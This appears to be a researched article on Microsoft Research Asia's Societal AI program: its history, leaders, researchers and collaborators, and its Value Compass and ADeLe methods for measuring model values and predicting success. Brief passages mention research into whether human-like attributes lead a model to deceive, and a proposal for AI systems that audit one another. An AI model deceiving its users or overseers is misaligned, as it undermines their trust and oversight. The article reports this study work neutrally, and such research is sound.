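# The Societal AI program at Microsoft Research Asia: origins, leadership and research team

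## How did the Societal AI program begin, and how has it developed since 2022?

Societal AI is a research program led by the computer scientist Xing Xie at Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA), the Asia-Pacific research organisation that Microsoft founded in Beijing in 1998. Its researchers study how artificial intelligence affects society and draw on psychology, sociology, law and philosophy to make AI systems safer. Most of this work concerns large language models (LLMs), AI models like the one behind ChatGPT that learn to produce language from very large amounts of text. In its early papers, the team often calls them "big models".

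Microsoft uses "responsible AI" as its general term for work on the fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability of AI. Value alignment means making an AI system's behaviour agree with human values. This is partly an engineering problem and partly a question of whose values count, so the lab sought social scientists.

Nearly all public information about the program's history comes from Microsoft. The dates of the events are fairly certain, but the starting point is less clear because Microsoft has placed it both in the mid-2010s, in research on recommendation systems, and in late 2022, around the release of ChatGPT.

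### Recommendation systems and privacy

In a May 2025 blog post, *Societal AI*, Microsoft Research traces the program to the lab's early work, "nearly a decade ago", on personalised recommendation systems, which choose the news stories or products each user sees. According to the post, this work revealed the risks of echo chambers, where users repeatedly meet the same views, and polarisation, where divisions between groups deepen. The lab then studied privacy, fairness and transparency, and Microsoft credits those studies with informing its broader approach to responsible AI.

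The only evidence for this is the company's own account, and the post names no study from those years. MSRA did work on recommendation before 2022. Xie (2022) presented one example in the talk slides *Responsible AI Research at Microsoft Research Asia*, a 2021 news recommender called Efficient-FedRec, but it addressed privacy rather than echo chambers.

Efficient-FedRec uses federated learning, a way of training a shared model without gathering users' data in one place. Each user's device computes a correction to the model from its own data and sends only that correction to the server. This takes a lot of communication and computing when the recommender contains a large language model, so the researchers split the model in two. The small part that represents the user runs on the device because it uses private data, while the much larger part that reads the news uses none and stays on the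 server. In a typical system, the news part holds 110 million of the 110.7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so the device handles only about 0.7 million.

So the lab had connected recommendation with responsible AI by 2021. This doesn't establish that it had found echo chambers around 2015, and Xie's slides don't mention echo chambers or polarisation.

### The workshop of October 2022

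Xie gave that talk on 24 October 2022 at a day-long online workshop called "Responsible AI: An Interdisciplinary Approach". Nine of the fourteen listed speakers came from universities. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. Zhu talked about Responsible AI @ MSR Summit 2022* (2022), a source outside Microsoft, also reports on the workshop and describes it as part of that year's Microsoft Research Summit.

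In Microsoft Research's *Responsible AI Workshop* (2022), the organisers wrote that they had invited social scientists because responsible AI research is mostly about how AI affects people and society, and sociologists, psychologists and media scholars had long studied such effects. They wanted sociologists to help analyse how AI could stratify society and polarise opinion. They hoped to learn from psychologists why people need transparent models and how best to show them a model's inner workings. They also wanted to use responsible AI methods to help solve problems in those other fields.

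Xie hosted the 75-minute panel. The panelists were Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, the legal scholar Rui Guo of Renmin University, Jun Zhu of Tsinghua University, the computational social scientist Jonathan Zhu of City University of Hong Kong, and Xiaohong Wan of Beijing Normal University, who studies the neural mechanisms of behaviour.

Fung's was the individual talk closest to the program's later concerns. Fung argued that cultures differ over ethical principles and may disagree on how to apply even the ones they share. Fung concluded that values should be defined outside the language model, as an input that people can change, and that engineers should not decide what that input contains. Jonathan Zhu wanted evaluations of AI products to be fully independent of the staff and data behind the product, as in evidence-based medicine. Two other speakers talked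 about measuring people. David Stillwell of Cambridge had predicted personality from 694 video interviews, and Fang Luo of Beijing Normal University had tested a game that measures creativity on 515 students. The program later applied psychometrics, the science used in both studies, to AI models.

Xie's keynote covered the lab's research on privacy, explainable machine learning, ethical language generation and robustness. Model size was a concern in all four areas. Xie traced the growth of language models from ELMo, with 94 million parameters, to Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion, and warned that big models endanger privacy, are hard to explain and may amplify bias and hate.

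One of Xie's examples was SELOR, a system that explains its predictions with short logical rules, for instance that a review containing "awesome" and "tasty" is positive. Xie compared it with an older method, SENN. In a user study, people could not correctly guess the model's prediction from more than 30 percent of SENN's explanations. Xie also showed GPT-2 completing a sentence about a woman's work with "housekeeper" and one about a black person with "criminal", and cited findings that toxic output persists, and social bias increases, as models grow. The lab's remedy, UDDIA, reduces toxicity and bias together as the model generates text, without additional training.

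After each of the three topics treated at length, Xie showed a slide of questions for other disciplines. Xie asked how a lawyer would strictly define private data, and how trust between people differs from trust between people and machines. On values, Xie asked how to align AI dynamically with human values, how to quantify and predict the impact of AI systems on society, and how to bring AI into existing sociological research. These questions already outlined most of the later program, and Xie presented them to the workshop about five weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

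### Lectures and workshops, 2022 to 2023

Four weeks after the workshop, the lab started a series of guest lectures. Wan gave the first on 21 November 2022, under nearly the same title as the workshop talk. The lecture was about how to judge whether someone is responsible for an action when the brain processes behind it are hidden. The lab's researchers asked, among other things, whether moral decisions come from fast intuition or slow deliberation. Microsoft Research's *Societal AI* (2023), the program's project page, lists sixteen lectures, the last on 4 July 2025.

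Three of the first four speakers were machine learning researchers, who spoke on fairness, defending models against deliberate attacks, and learning from flawed data, but lawyers and social scientists gave eight of the next twelve lectures. In March 2023, the political scientist Tianguang Meng of Tsinghua University presented opinion surveys and social media data on public worries about AI ethics. In May, Sangchul Park of Seoul National University argued against regulating all "high-risk" AI under a single law, saying that a self-driving car, a credit-scoring model and a text generator do different kinds of harm and need different rules.

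MSRA also held three online workshops in the first half of 2023. Microsoft Research's list of events for the program gives only the month for the first two. The February workshop covered the ethics of big models, using GPT, Galactica, CLIP and DALL·E 2 as examples. The project page lists a Chinese article on a related topic, the legal and ethical challenges of big models, including intellectual property, privacy and misuse. The April workshop covered how big models relate to human cognition and behaviour, and what they mean for education.

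The third workshop, held behind closed doors on 16 May, brought together scholars of AI and sociology. Xie chaired it with Fangzhao Wu of MSRA and Junming Huang of Princeton University. According to Microsoft Research's *The Workshop on AI's impact on Society and Advancements in Technology* (2023), the Princeton sociologist Yu Xie opened with a keynote on inequality, arguing that technology is cumulative and advances faster with a large population, so China and the United States have an advantage in AI that may widen the gap between countries. James Evans, a University of Chicago sociologist who had also spoken in October 2022, argued that a "logic of control" would not be enough to keep AI in line. Evans wanted to add a "logic of care" and a diversity of AI systems that could audit and balance one another. The two panels used ChatGPT as their main example and discussed jobs, class mobility,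 misinformation, research and teaching.

By then the lab's own research was changing too, as team member Xiaoyuan Yi describes in *My Research Reflections 2025 Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025). After joining Microsoft, Yi was assigned to connect language generation with responsible AI, and published seven papers with colleagues in a year and a half on toxicity, bias, misinformation and related problems. After ChatGPT was released, many language researchers felt that their field "no longer existed". In mid-2023 the team started Value Compass, a project to define human values in a form that researchers can measure in AI models and use to align them.

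### When the name changed

The 2022 workshop had "Responsible AI" in its title, and the project page describes the first three lectures, held through 13 December 2022, as part of a "Responsible AI" series. The description of the May 2023 workshop does not use the name "Societal AI". The earliest dated evidence of the new name is the project page, which Microsoft created on 27 December 2023 at a web address ending in "societal-ai".

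That date is uncertain, since Microsoft has saved 124 revisions of the page and may have changed its title in one of them. But the lab used "Societal AI" in the headline of its 2024 call for visiting scholars and in the title of a workshop that November. The lab probably adopted the name in 2023, after the May workshop, and was using it regularly in 2024.

Societal AI is the newer name for one program within Microsoft's larger responsible AI effort. Microsoft still used the older term in 2025, when it described the October 2022 workshop as part of its commitment to responsible AI. The project page lists both that workshop and the "Responsible AI" lectures under Societal AI, which makes the name look older than it is.

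### The white paper and the two origin stories

In 2024 the lab presented the program under its new name to outside audiences. On 5 July it hosted a day of the Summer Institute in Computational Social Science at its headquarters, with Xie and Yi among the speakers (Microsoft Research, *MSRA Day for SICSS*, 2024). On the same day, Diyi Yang of Stanford University gave a lecture on what LLMs can do for social science, as part of the program's lecture series.

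A workshop for the lab's advisory board followed in Beijing on 14 November. According to Microsoft Research's *2024 MSR Asia TAB Workshop* (2024), Xie gave the keynote, on using insights from social science to tackle AI's problems. One of Microsoft Research's aims for the day was to gather critical feedback on the "core questions and concepts" of Societal AI, which suggests that a version of the research agenda already existed.

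The finished agenda came out four months later as a white paper, Shi, Li and Xie (2025), in *Societal AI*, a Microsoft technical report dated March 2025 that also credits the "Societal AI Team". It sets out ten research questions. On 5 May Microsoft publicised it with the blog post and with a podcast interview with Xie, Microsoft Research Podcast's *Abstracts* (2025). (The podcast's web page dates the blog post to May 2024. This must be a slip, as the white paper did not exist yet.)

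The two accounts of the program's origin appeared on the same day. The blog post traces the program to a decade of work that started with recommendation systems. In the interview, published in full by Microsoft Research's *Abstracts*, Xie said that the idea for the white paper arose in response to a shift in AI, "particularly since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022". Xie added that the lab had felt a strong urgency to understand these changes and had spent the previous 30 months exploring them with experts from psychology, sociology, law and philosophy.

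The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. Xie was explaining the origin of a white paper, not of the whole program. Later in the same interview, Xie said that responsible AI had been developing within Microsoft for about a decade, which is roughly the span in the blog post. The blog post opens with the October 2022 workshop and discusses the earlier work on recommendation systems only further down.

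The lab was already worried about big models and asking other disciplines for help before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT did not start its collaboration with social scientists. *Responsible AI* (2022), Microsoft Research's original announcement of the workshop, is dated 26 September 2022, about nine weeks before ChatGPT's release. The first two lectures also took place before the release, the second only a day before. Even Xie's 30 months start in early November 2022 when counted back from May 2025.

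ChatGPT changed the collaboration's focus. Before it, the lab mostly wanted help with known defects of its models, such as leaked data, opaque decisions and biased text. By May 2023 it was asking sociologists about employment and class, and within months it had a project on human values. Yi, who worked on both the earlier and the later research, calls 2023 a turning point. The evidence fits a program that grew out of existing responsible AI research, became interdisciplinary in autumn 2022 and took up its present subject in 2023. The recommendation research may well have contributed to the program, but nothing Microsoft cites shows that it led to the workshop.

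### From 2025 to late 2026

The lectures continued for two months after the white paper was publicised. In June 2025 the sociologist Bernard Koch, a panelist at the May 2023 workshop, argued that judging AI by benchmark scores had favoured deep learning and discouraged alternatives that might have been easier to interpret. According to Microsoft Research Asia, a visiting scholar worked in Beijing for half a year on the trustworthiness of large models. One question was whether giving a model human-like attributes changes its values or causes it to deceive.

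The newest event on the project page is the Global AI Values Challenge. According to Microsoft Research's *Global AI Value Challenge* (2026), the lab invited researchers and students to submit realistic moral dilemmas between May and 31 August 2026, each with a proposed answer and a justification. One example is what an AI system should do when honesty conflicts with kindness. Reviewers first test each dilemma on AI models and keep only the ones the models fail to answer correctly. Experts in fields such as psychology, philosophy and computer science then judge originality, logic and the quality of the justification. Each accepted entry earns 200 or 500 yuan and may be added to a global dataset for research on value alignment.

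In the first stage, reviewers reject a dilemma if a model got it right, so they need a right answer to compare with. This is awkward because Fung had warned in 2022 that cultures disagree about what is right. The lab's safeguard is to recruit widely. On the competition's site, Microsoft Research Asia's *Global AI Values Challenge*, it especially encourages people with diverse cultural perspectives to enter. That site calls the contest "invitation-based", but the event page calls it open.

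Microsoft Research created the event page on 9 June 2026 and revised the project page three days later. The revised page links to a publication identified only by its number, 1167325. If Microsoft numbers its pages in order, as it seems to do for events, the entry probably dates from late 2025 or the first half of 2026, well after the white paper.

By June 2026 the program had two named research projects, Value Compass and CompanionX, according to the research tab of Microsoft Research's *Societal AI* page. CompanionX develops AI agents with social intelligence and empathy for uses such as customer service, personal coaching, game characters and large simulations of society.

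## Who leads the program, and who does its research?

Xing Xie leads Societal AI. A small group of researchers at Microsoft Research Asia works on it with academics, mostly at universities in East Asia. Lidong Zhou, who runs the lab, has publicly endorsed the program. Societal AI seems to be a shared program with no staff of its own, so its contributors are easier to identify than its members.

### Xing Xie

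Xie joined MSRA in July 2001, the year Xie completed a doctorate, and has worked there since. According to Xie's Microsoft Research staff profile (*Xing Xie*, as of April 2026), Xie graduated in 1996 from the University of Science and Technology of China, in its special class for gifted teenagers, and earned the doctorate there under the computer scientist Guoliang Chen.

Xie won a Microsoft award for young scholars in 1999, before he took the job and the first time the company gave the award, according to HKUST (Guangzhou)'s undated online biography, *XIE Xing 谢幸*. The biography lists more than 300 papers, 40,000 citations and an h-index of 100, meaning that at least 100 of his papers have 100 or more citations each. These figures probably date from 2023, the year of the latest award it mentions.

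Xie built a reputation in data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of data, and in social computing, the use of computers to study social behaviour. Between 2019 and 2023, conferences on geographic information, data mining and mobile data gave Xie four awards and an honourable mention for papers of lasting influence. Such awards usually go to papers about ten years old, so the work they honour long predates Societal AI.

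Two versions of Xie's Microsoft Research profile show how far the work has moved since then. The July 2024 version lists a 2017 book on mobile data mining, a 2018 article on personalised recommendation, two news datasets and a 2022 textbook on recommendation systems. It also lists a May 2017 television appearance about research on inferring people's personalities and matching them, so Xie was interested in measuring people five years before the workshop with psychologists. By April 2026 the profile no longer listed any of these, or a post on the editorial board of a journal on recommender systems, and the oldest item listed was the October 2022 workshop.

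The 2018 article is also relevant to the program's disputed origins, because it shows that Xie was working on recommendation well before the 2021 system described above, though still not as early as the "nearly a decade" before 2025 that Microsoft gives.

Xie rose quickly through the lab's management. Microsoft Research's *News & features* lists Xie as a senior principal research manager in December 2023. By July 2024 Xie was a partner research manager, and Microsoft Research still used that title in its description of the May 2025 podcast. The byline on the same page has the newer title, assistant managing director, probably because the website updates bylines automatically. The white paper's blog post also had the newer title by January 2026, so Microsoft most likely promoted Xie between May 2025 and January 2026, after the white paper came out. Xie was still assistant managing director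 in April 2026. The Chinese version of the title means deputy head of the institute.

Xie's work for the program suggests that Xie leads it. Xie hosted the 2022 panel, co-chaired the November 2024 workshop, wrote the white paper with two colleagues and has spoken for the program in public. But the project page names no director and doesn't list Xie among its researchers. The 2026 profile describes Xie's team as working on data mining, social computing and responsible AI, and doesn't call it the Societal AI team.

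### Lidong Zhou

Zhou became managing director of MSRA in 2021 and still held the post in September 2026, according to Microsoft Research. Zhou's field is distributed systems, in which many computers work together as one. After earning a doctorate at Cornell University, Zhou joined Microsoft in 2002 and worked at its research labs in Silicon Valley and Redmond before moving to MSRA.

At the time of Zhou's appointment, Microsoft Research said the managing director was responsible for all the lab's research and development in Beijing and Shanghai, and for its work with academic and industrial partners in the region. Societal AI falls under both duties. Zhou took over in 2021, the year before the October 2022 workshop, from Hsiao-Wuen Hon, who had run the lab for 14 years.

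This doesn't make Zhou a founder of the program. Zhou's clearest contribution is a paragraph supporting the white paper, which Microsoft Research published on the project page. In it, Zhou argued that building more powerful models is not enough and that researchers must examine how AI interacts with "human values, institutions, and diverse cultural contexts". Zhou also praised "our Societal AI team" for working with social scientists around the world and invited more experts to join.

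Zhou is not a named author of the white paper and was not on the seven-person committee that organised the November 2024 workshop. Doug Burger, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, opened the workshop with Xie.

The sociologist James Evans, who wrote the other endorsement on the page, called the white paper "a critical first step" and said the field would also need strong systems of oversight. This is an outside opinion, but Evans had by then spoken at two of the lab's workshops and given one of its lectures.

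### The researchers at the lab

In June 2026, Microsoft Research's project page listed six researchers: Jianxun Lian, Fangzhao Wu, Jing Yao, Xiaoyuan Yi, Haotian Li and Yang Ou. The November 2024 workshop program, published by Microsoft Research, is the best guide to what most of them do. Lian, Yi and Wu co-chaired the workshop, and each led a session on a different part of the subject.

Yi, who worked on language generation before Value Compass, led the session on human values and social equity. Yi also presented the Value Compass Leaderboard, which compares the values of different models, at an alignment workshop run by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI.

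Yao, whose title was researcher, spoke in Yi's session about the related problem of how to tell what values a model's answers express. Yao presented CLAVE, a tool that uses a large language model to pick out the values in an answer and a small one that learns to judge them as human annotators would. Yao also described using the results to find which models come closest to a particular country's values.

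Wu led the session on the opportunities and risks of generative AI for society. The workshop's speaker biographies place Wu in the lab's Social Computing group and list safety, privacy, copyright and social impact as Wu's main interests (Microsoft Research, 2024). Lian's session was about using language models in social science, especially to simulate human behavior. Ou's role is less clear because the project page gives only the name.

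### Jindong Wang and Xiting Wang

Two senior researchers who helped start the lecture series are not on the 2026 list. Xiting Wang chaired the first lecture, in November 2022, and three weeks later Jindong Wang moderated the third, on defending models against attack.

Jindong Wang stayed involved for at least two years. The schedule for the November 2024 workshop still listed MSRA as Wang's employer. Wang spoke there about two projects. One used generative AI to simulate competition in society. The other drew on social theories to help models adapt to different cultures, since most models are trained on largely Western material. Like the program, Wang had moved from studying the reliability of models towards social questions.

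Xiting Wang's later role is harder to trace. The project page names a chair for only the first three lectures, so Wang could have helped with later ones without appearing on the page.

If both have left the program, Jindong Wang left after November 2024 and Xiting Wang after November 2022. But their absence from the list is weak evidence that they left, because the list covers the project rather than the whole lab and also omits Xie and the program manager Beibei Shi, who were both central to the white paper. Their absence also doesn't show that either researcher moved to another employer or stopped writing papers with the team.

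The early group included people who are not among the six now listed. Dongsheng Li, Bin Zhu and Huishuai Zhang all asked the speakers questions in the first lectures.

### Beibei Shi and Haotian Li

Shi manages the program and is the contact for anyone who wants to collaborate with it. Shi chaired the November 2024 workshop with Xie and introduced Xie's keynote. Microsoft Research lists Shi as the first author of the white paper, ahead of Li and Xie. A program manager is not usually the first author of a research report, but this report is an agenda that draws on experts in many fields, and bringing them together is a large part of Shi's job.

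Li's title is researcher. Of the six people on the 2026 list, only Li is a named author of the white paper, though the "Societal AI Team" is also credited and presumably includes some of the others. According to Microsoft Research, Shi, Li and Xie wrote the blog post that publicised the white paper.

Shi's title is one sign that parts of the project page are out of date. The page calls Shi a senior research program manager, but the byline of the blog post, as Microsoft Research displayed it in January 2026, has "Principal Research PM" where Shi's title would be.

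### Outside collaborators

The project page of Microsoft Research also names sixteen academics from outside the company. Their projects are as follows.

| Academics | Field and institution | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Fang Luo; Luning Sun | Psychology, Beijing Normal University; psychometrics, University of Cambridge | Bringing together the assessment of human and big-model abilities |
| Tianguang Meng | Political science, Tsinghua University | The effect of LLMs on occupations in China |
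| Rui Guo; Haijun Jin | Law, Renmin University of China | Helping LLMs comply with legal requirements |
| Yong Lim; Sangchul Park | Law, Seoul National University | Stereotypes in language models |
| JinYeong Bak | Computing, Sungkyunkwan University | Generating arguments that agree with human values |
| Steven Euijong Whang | Computing, Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology | Privacy, fairness and robustness |
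| Masashi Sugiyama | Computing, University of Tokyo | Robust machine learning |
| Xu Chen | AI, Renmin University of China | Simulating society with human-like LLMs |
| Weiran Huang | AI, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | A mathematical measure for evaluating LLMs |
| Linus Huang | Humanities, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Value alignment that adapts to the user |
| José Hernández-Orallo | AI evaluation, Universitat Politècnica de València and University of Cambridge | Evaluation as a problem of prediction |
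| Ryan Whalen; Rita Matulionyte | Law, University of Hong Kong; law, Macquarie University | Copyright protection for users' data |

Ten of the sixteen work outside computer science, so the program's claim to be interdisciplinary holds for its projects as well as its events. Six of those ten are in law. No sociologist has a project on the page, although Xie names sociology among the program's main partner disciplines. Sociologists such as Evans, Yu Xie and Bernard Koch have given lectures and joined panels.

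Zhou's description of a worldwide collaboration also fits the events better than the projects. Thirteen of the sixteen academics work in mainland China, Hong Kong, South Korea or Japan, and none is at an American university.

The lab met many of these people through its own events. At least eight of them spoke at the October 2022 workshop or gave a lecture in the series. Whang, for example, used the second lecture to suggest several topics for joint work with the lab.

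Microsoft has supported the collaborators through several schemes, including StarTrack Scholars, which brings academics to MSRA as visitors. The program had Societal AI as a theme in 2024 and took on Xu Chen, Weiran Huang and Linus Huang. Linus Huang, a humanities scholar, proposed a way for AI systems to handle people's disagreements about values. His project combines several AI agents with moral foundations theory, a psychological account of the basic concerns behind moral judgements, and aims to let a system adapt to different values without extensive retraining. Xie's profile still advertised StarTrack in late 2025, with a deadline of 15 December.

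Whalen and Matulionyte joined through a second scheme, Microsoft Research's AI & Society Fellows, which asked them both to work on how to protect the copyright in users' data in the age of LLMs. At the November 2024 workshop, Matulionyte drew on a survey of public opinion to discuss when people should have to disclose that they used AI to make something.

Xie's profile also lists a call from a third scheme, Accelerate Foundation Models Research, which may be how Microsoft supported Hernández-Orallo. The project page lists Hernández-Orallo in a separate table, between the StarTrack scholars and the AI & Society fellows. In a July 2024 lecture to the lab, Hernández-Orallo argued that evaluators should try to predict whether a model will work in a given situation instead of asking whether it is accurate or safe in general. ADeLe, an evaluation method that Xie and Lexin Zhou later presented on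 Microsoft's research blog, is also meant for prediction.

The other ten academics, from Luo to Sugiyama, appear in one table. It is unclear which scheme supported them or how much money any of the sixteen received. Luo and Sun's project is closest to the program's central idea. Both study how to measure people, and their project applies that experience to big models. In October 2023 Xie listed a paper on the same idea, *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*.

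## What is the program for, and what research has followed?

Microsoft gives two reasons for Societal AI. AI is changing society in ways that computer scientists can't study on their own, and social science can help solve technical problems in AI. The program's two main lines of research follow from the second reason. The team has built Value Compass Benchmarks, a platform that measures the values of language models, and has helped develop ADeLe, a method for predicting whether a model will succeed at a task. Both apply ideas from the study of people to machines. The evidence that this approach works is fairly good for abilities and much weaker for values.

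### The stated aims

In the May 2025 Microsoft Research podcast, Xie said that AI is "no longer just a technical tool" and is "becoming a social actor". Xie meant that researchers should study AI as a changing system that interacts with human values, thinking, culture and government. Xie hoped that working with social scientists would let the field design systems well from the start instead of fixing them after something goes wrong.

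Xie's main example of a technical problem was value alignment. Engineers who want a model to follow human values must first define those values, and philosophers and sociologists have worked on that for hundreds of years. Xie also wanted help from psychometricians, who know how to design tests, because a model that looks safe may not be. Xie said the collaboration was "not easy" because the two sides use different vocabularies and work at different speeds. The lab tried to find common ground through workshops, visits, joint projects and shared interns.

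In its blog post on the white paper, Microsoft Research lists three principles behind the agenda:

- **Harmony:** AI should minimise conflict and build trust, so that people accept it.
- **Synergy:** AI should complement human abilities, so that people and machines together achieve what neither could alone.
- **Resilience:** AI should be robust and able to adapt as technology and society change.

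These are broad aims, and the post doesn't explain how anyone would measure progress towards them. The ten research questions are more specific. Xie said that they run in two directions, how AI affects society and how social science can help with technical problems, but didn't sort them one by one. Six are mainly about building AI:

- How can developers align AI with diverse human values and ethical principles?
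- How can they make it fair and inclusive across cultures, regions and groups?
- How can they keep it safe, reliable and controllable as it becomes more autonomous?
- How can people and AI work together in ways that enhance human abilities?
- How can researchers evaluate AI on tasks and in settings that nobody foresaw?
- How can they make its decisions easier to interpret?

The other four are about its effects:

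- How will AI change human thinking, learning and creativity?
- How will it change work and business?
- How will it change research methods in the social sciences?
- How should regulation evolve, and how can it encourage countries to cooperate?

According to Microsoft Research's project page, the team concentrates on three subjects from the first group: evaluation, value alignment, and safety and controllability. Safety overlaps heavily with the other two. When the podcast host asked what framework the lab used to study safety, Xie said that alignment is needed to embed values in a model and evaluation is needed to check that the model does the right thing.

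### How Value Compass scores a model's values

Most safety tests look for problems already on a list, such as toxic language or social bias. Value Compass starts from a theory in psychology that a small number of basic values guide people's behaviour across many situations. If models have something similar, measuring it might reveal risks that nobody has listed yet.

The project's early papers, from 2023, include *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values*, a survey of what alignment should aim for, and DeNEVIL, a method for inferring a model's values from the text it generates. The later platform, described in *Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025), builds on DeNEVIL and scores 33 models on 27 dimensions from four value systems.

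| System | Where it comes from | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's theory of basic values | Psychology | 10, including self-direction, conformity and benevolence |
| Moral foundations theory | Psychology | 5: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity |
| LLMs' unique value system | A 2024 study of language models by Yi, Xie and others | 6, in three pairs |
| Safety taxonomy | AI safety research | 6 areas of risk, such as toxicity |

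One test prompt asks a model to compare learning through experience with traditional, structured teaching. OpenAI's o3-mini favoured learning through experience because it encourages creativity and critical thinking. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, preferred standardised teaching because it gives every student the basics.

The platform turns such replies into scores with CLAVE, the two-model tool that Yao presented in November 2024. CLAVE's large model restates each reply as a short, general idea, such as "Encourage human to succeed". Its small model then links that idea to a value, in this case achievement. For the teaching prompt, o3-mini's reply expresses self-direction and stimulation, and DeepSeek-R1's expresses conformity.

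A model's score on a value is the average of these judgements over many prompts and replies:

score(model, value) ≈ average of F(x, y)

Here x is a prompt, y is one of the model's replies to it, and F is CLAVE's judgement of how far the reply reflects the value. As a simplified example, suppose F is 1 when a reply supports conformity and 0 when it doesn't. A model that supports conformity in 60 of 100 replies then scores 0.6.

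Yao and colleagues present the teaching example as evidence that the scores are accurate, but this evidence is weak. The platform calculates scores from replies like these, so the two should agree. The scores would be more convincing if they predicted what a model does in a different kind of situation, such as carrying out a task for a user.

Their case against multiple-choice tests is stronger. They argue that these tests measure whether a model knows the approved answer, not whether it acts on it. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-70B-Chat on moral foundations. Both models scored implausibly high on moral judgements and questionnaires, but much lower when they had to write freely in response to a scenario.

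The platform also generates new prompts whenever a developer releases or updates a model. This makes it harder for models to do well by having seen the test in training. The generator looks for prompts that maximise

(1 − α) × D + α × I

where D is how much the models' values differ in their replies, I is how strongly the replies express values at all, and α sets the balance between the two. Without I, the generator could produce prompts that separate the models for reasons unrelated to values.

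To test this, the researchers compared the new prompts with a fixed test on o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini-2.0-Pro and Llama-3.3-70B. All four models scored nearly the same on the fixed test but differed clearly on the new prompts. These differences were to be expected, because the generator selects prompts on which models differ. The result doesn't show how much the models differ in everyday use. Changing the prompts also makes it hard to follow one model over time, because its score could change even if the model hasn't.

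The researchers also asked 15 people to try the platform. Six worked on AI safety or alignment, five in other areas of AI and four outside AI. They generally found the platform effective and more informative than safety benchmarks. It scored 81.5 on a standard usability scale, better than about 90 percent of applications. These results show that the participants liked using the platform, but they had no way to check whether the scores it gave were right.

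One feature lets users set their own weight for each value and see which model fits best. This partly meets Fung's demand, at the 2022 workshop, that people, not engineers, should choose a model's values. Users can also compare models with countries, using Schwartz scores from large social surveys. Yao and colleagues concede that these surveys cover only a few cultures and that data on underrepresented ones are hard to get.

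### Do human values and tests fit a model?

All this assumes that a model has something stable enough to call values, and that theories about people also apply to it. Some of the program's own collaborators had doubts about this from the start. In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, which Xie co-authored, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) warned that tests designed for humans could be misleading when applied to AI.

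One of their objections is that language models may answer personality questionnaires inconsistently. People give much the same answers if a researcher rewords the questions without changing their meaning, but a model may answer quite differently after a change as small as reversing the order of the questions. Its answers may then reflect patterns in its training data rather than a trait.

The other is about what the answers mean. A reply that indicates conformity in a person may indicate something else in a model. Similarly, quick thinking is a sign of intelligence in people, but small AI models usually run faster than large ones and aren't more intelligent.

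The sociologist James Evans raised a related problem in a September 2024 lecture to the lab. According to Microsoft Research, Evans listed nine weaknesses of models as stand-ins for people, including a bias towards socially acceptable answers and a tendency to give uniform ones. Evans is also a co-author of *Value Compass Benchmarks*, so these doubts come from inside the project too. (So Evans's endorsement of the white paper is less independent than it looks.)

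Yao and colleagues accept that human values "may not seamlessly transfer" to AI, because humans and AI think differently. To address this, they judge models by what the models write in realistic situations rather than by questionnaires, and they include a value system that researchers derived from language models by adapting the methods psychologists use to identify human traits.

These answers help only partly. Fifteen of the 27 dimensions still come from theories about humans, and the comparison with countries depends entirely on one of those theories. Open-ended prompts avoid the problem of models that know the right answer without acting on it, but consistency remains a problem because a model's free writing can also change with the wording of the prompt.

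Wang and colleagues suggested giving a model the same test several times, or two equivalent versions of it, to check whether the scores agree. They also suggested comparing the variation within one model with the variation between people. If a model's scores change as much from prompt to prompt as scores differ from person to person, it makes little sense to treat the model as one individual with one set of values. The main experiments on Value Compass Benchmarks include no such check. Until someone does one, it is safest to read a score as a description of how a model responded to a particular set of prompts.

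### From psychometrics to ADeLe

The 2023 psychometrics paper also made a proposal that has led to firmer results. Developers usually test AI on collections of tasks, but nobody can list every task that people will give a general-purpose model. Wang and colleagues proposed instead measuring "constructs", which are underlying abilities or traits, such as spatial reasoning, that affect performance on many tasks. Researchers would identify the constructs, write test items for them, and check that the test gives consistent results (reliability) and measures what it is meant to (validity).

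They favoured scoring with item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of answers. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that these estimates depend on which models take the test and can change whenever new models join. Their method, ADeLe, instead bases difficulty on written descriptions of what each question demands.

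ADeLe rates every question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves the room, Anne moves Sally's marble, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

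Rating questions by hand would be slow, so the researchers had GPT-4o apply the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample and agreed well with one another. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus they reached.

Next, the researchers ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50 percent chance of success, provided that nothing else about the question is more demanding. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 on knowledge of natural science and answered 62 percent of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the hardest ones 500 times would lower that figure to below 40 percent, but its ability score would still be 4.3, because the score doesn't depend on the mix of questions.

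Researchers can use both sets of numbers to explain why a model fails. For example, if a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the question's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability is only 2.

The profiles also showed what benchmarks actually test. For instance, a civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also required considerable ability in several other areas. Model size made the most difference to knowledge. Models that reason step by step before answering were better at logic and mathematics. They also appeared to be better at understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested this.

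### How well ADeLe predicts success

For each model, the researchers trained a simple statistical predictor on the ratings. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They compared the predictor with a language model they had trained to make the same predictions from the question's text. The averages below give more weight to stronger models.

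| What the predictor had not seen | ADeLe ratings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | Dropped sharply |

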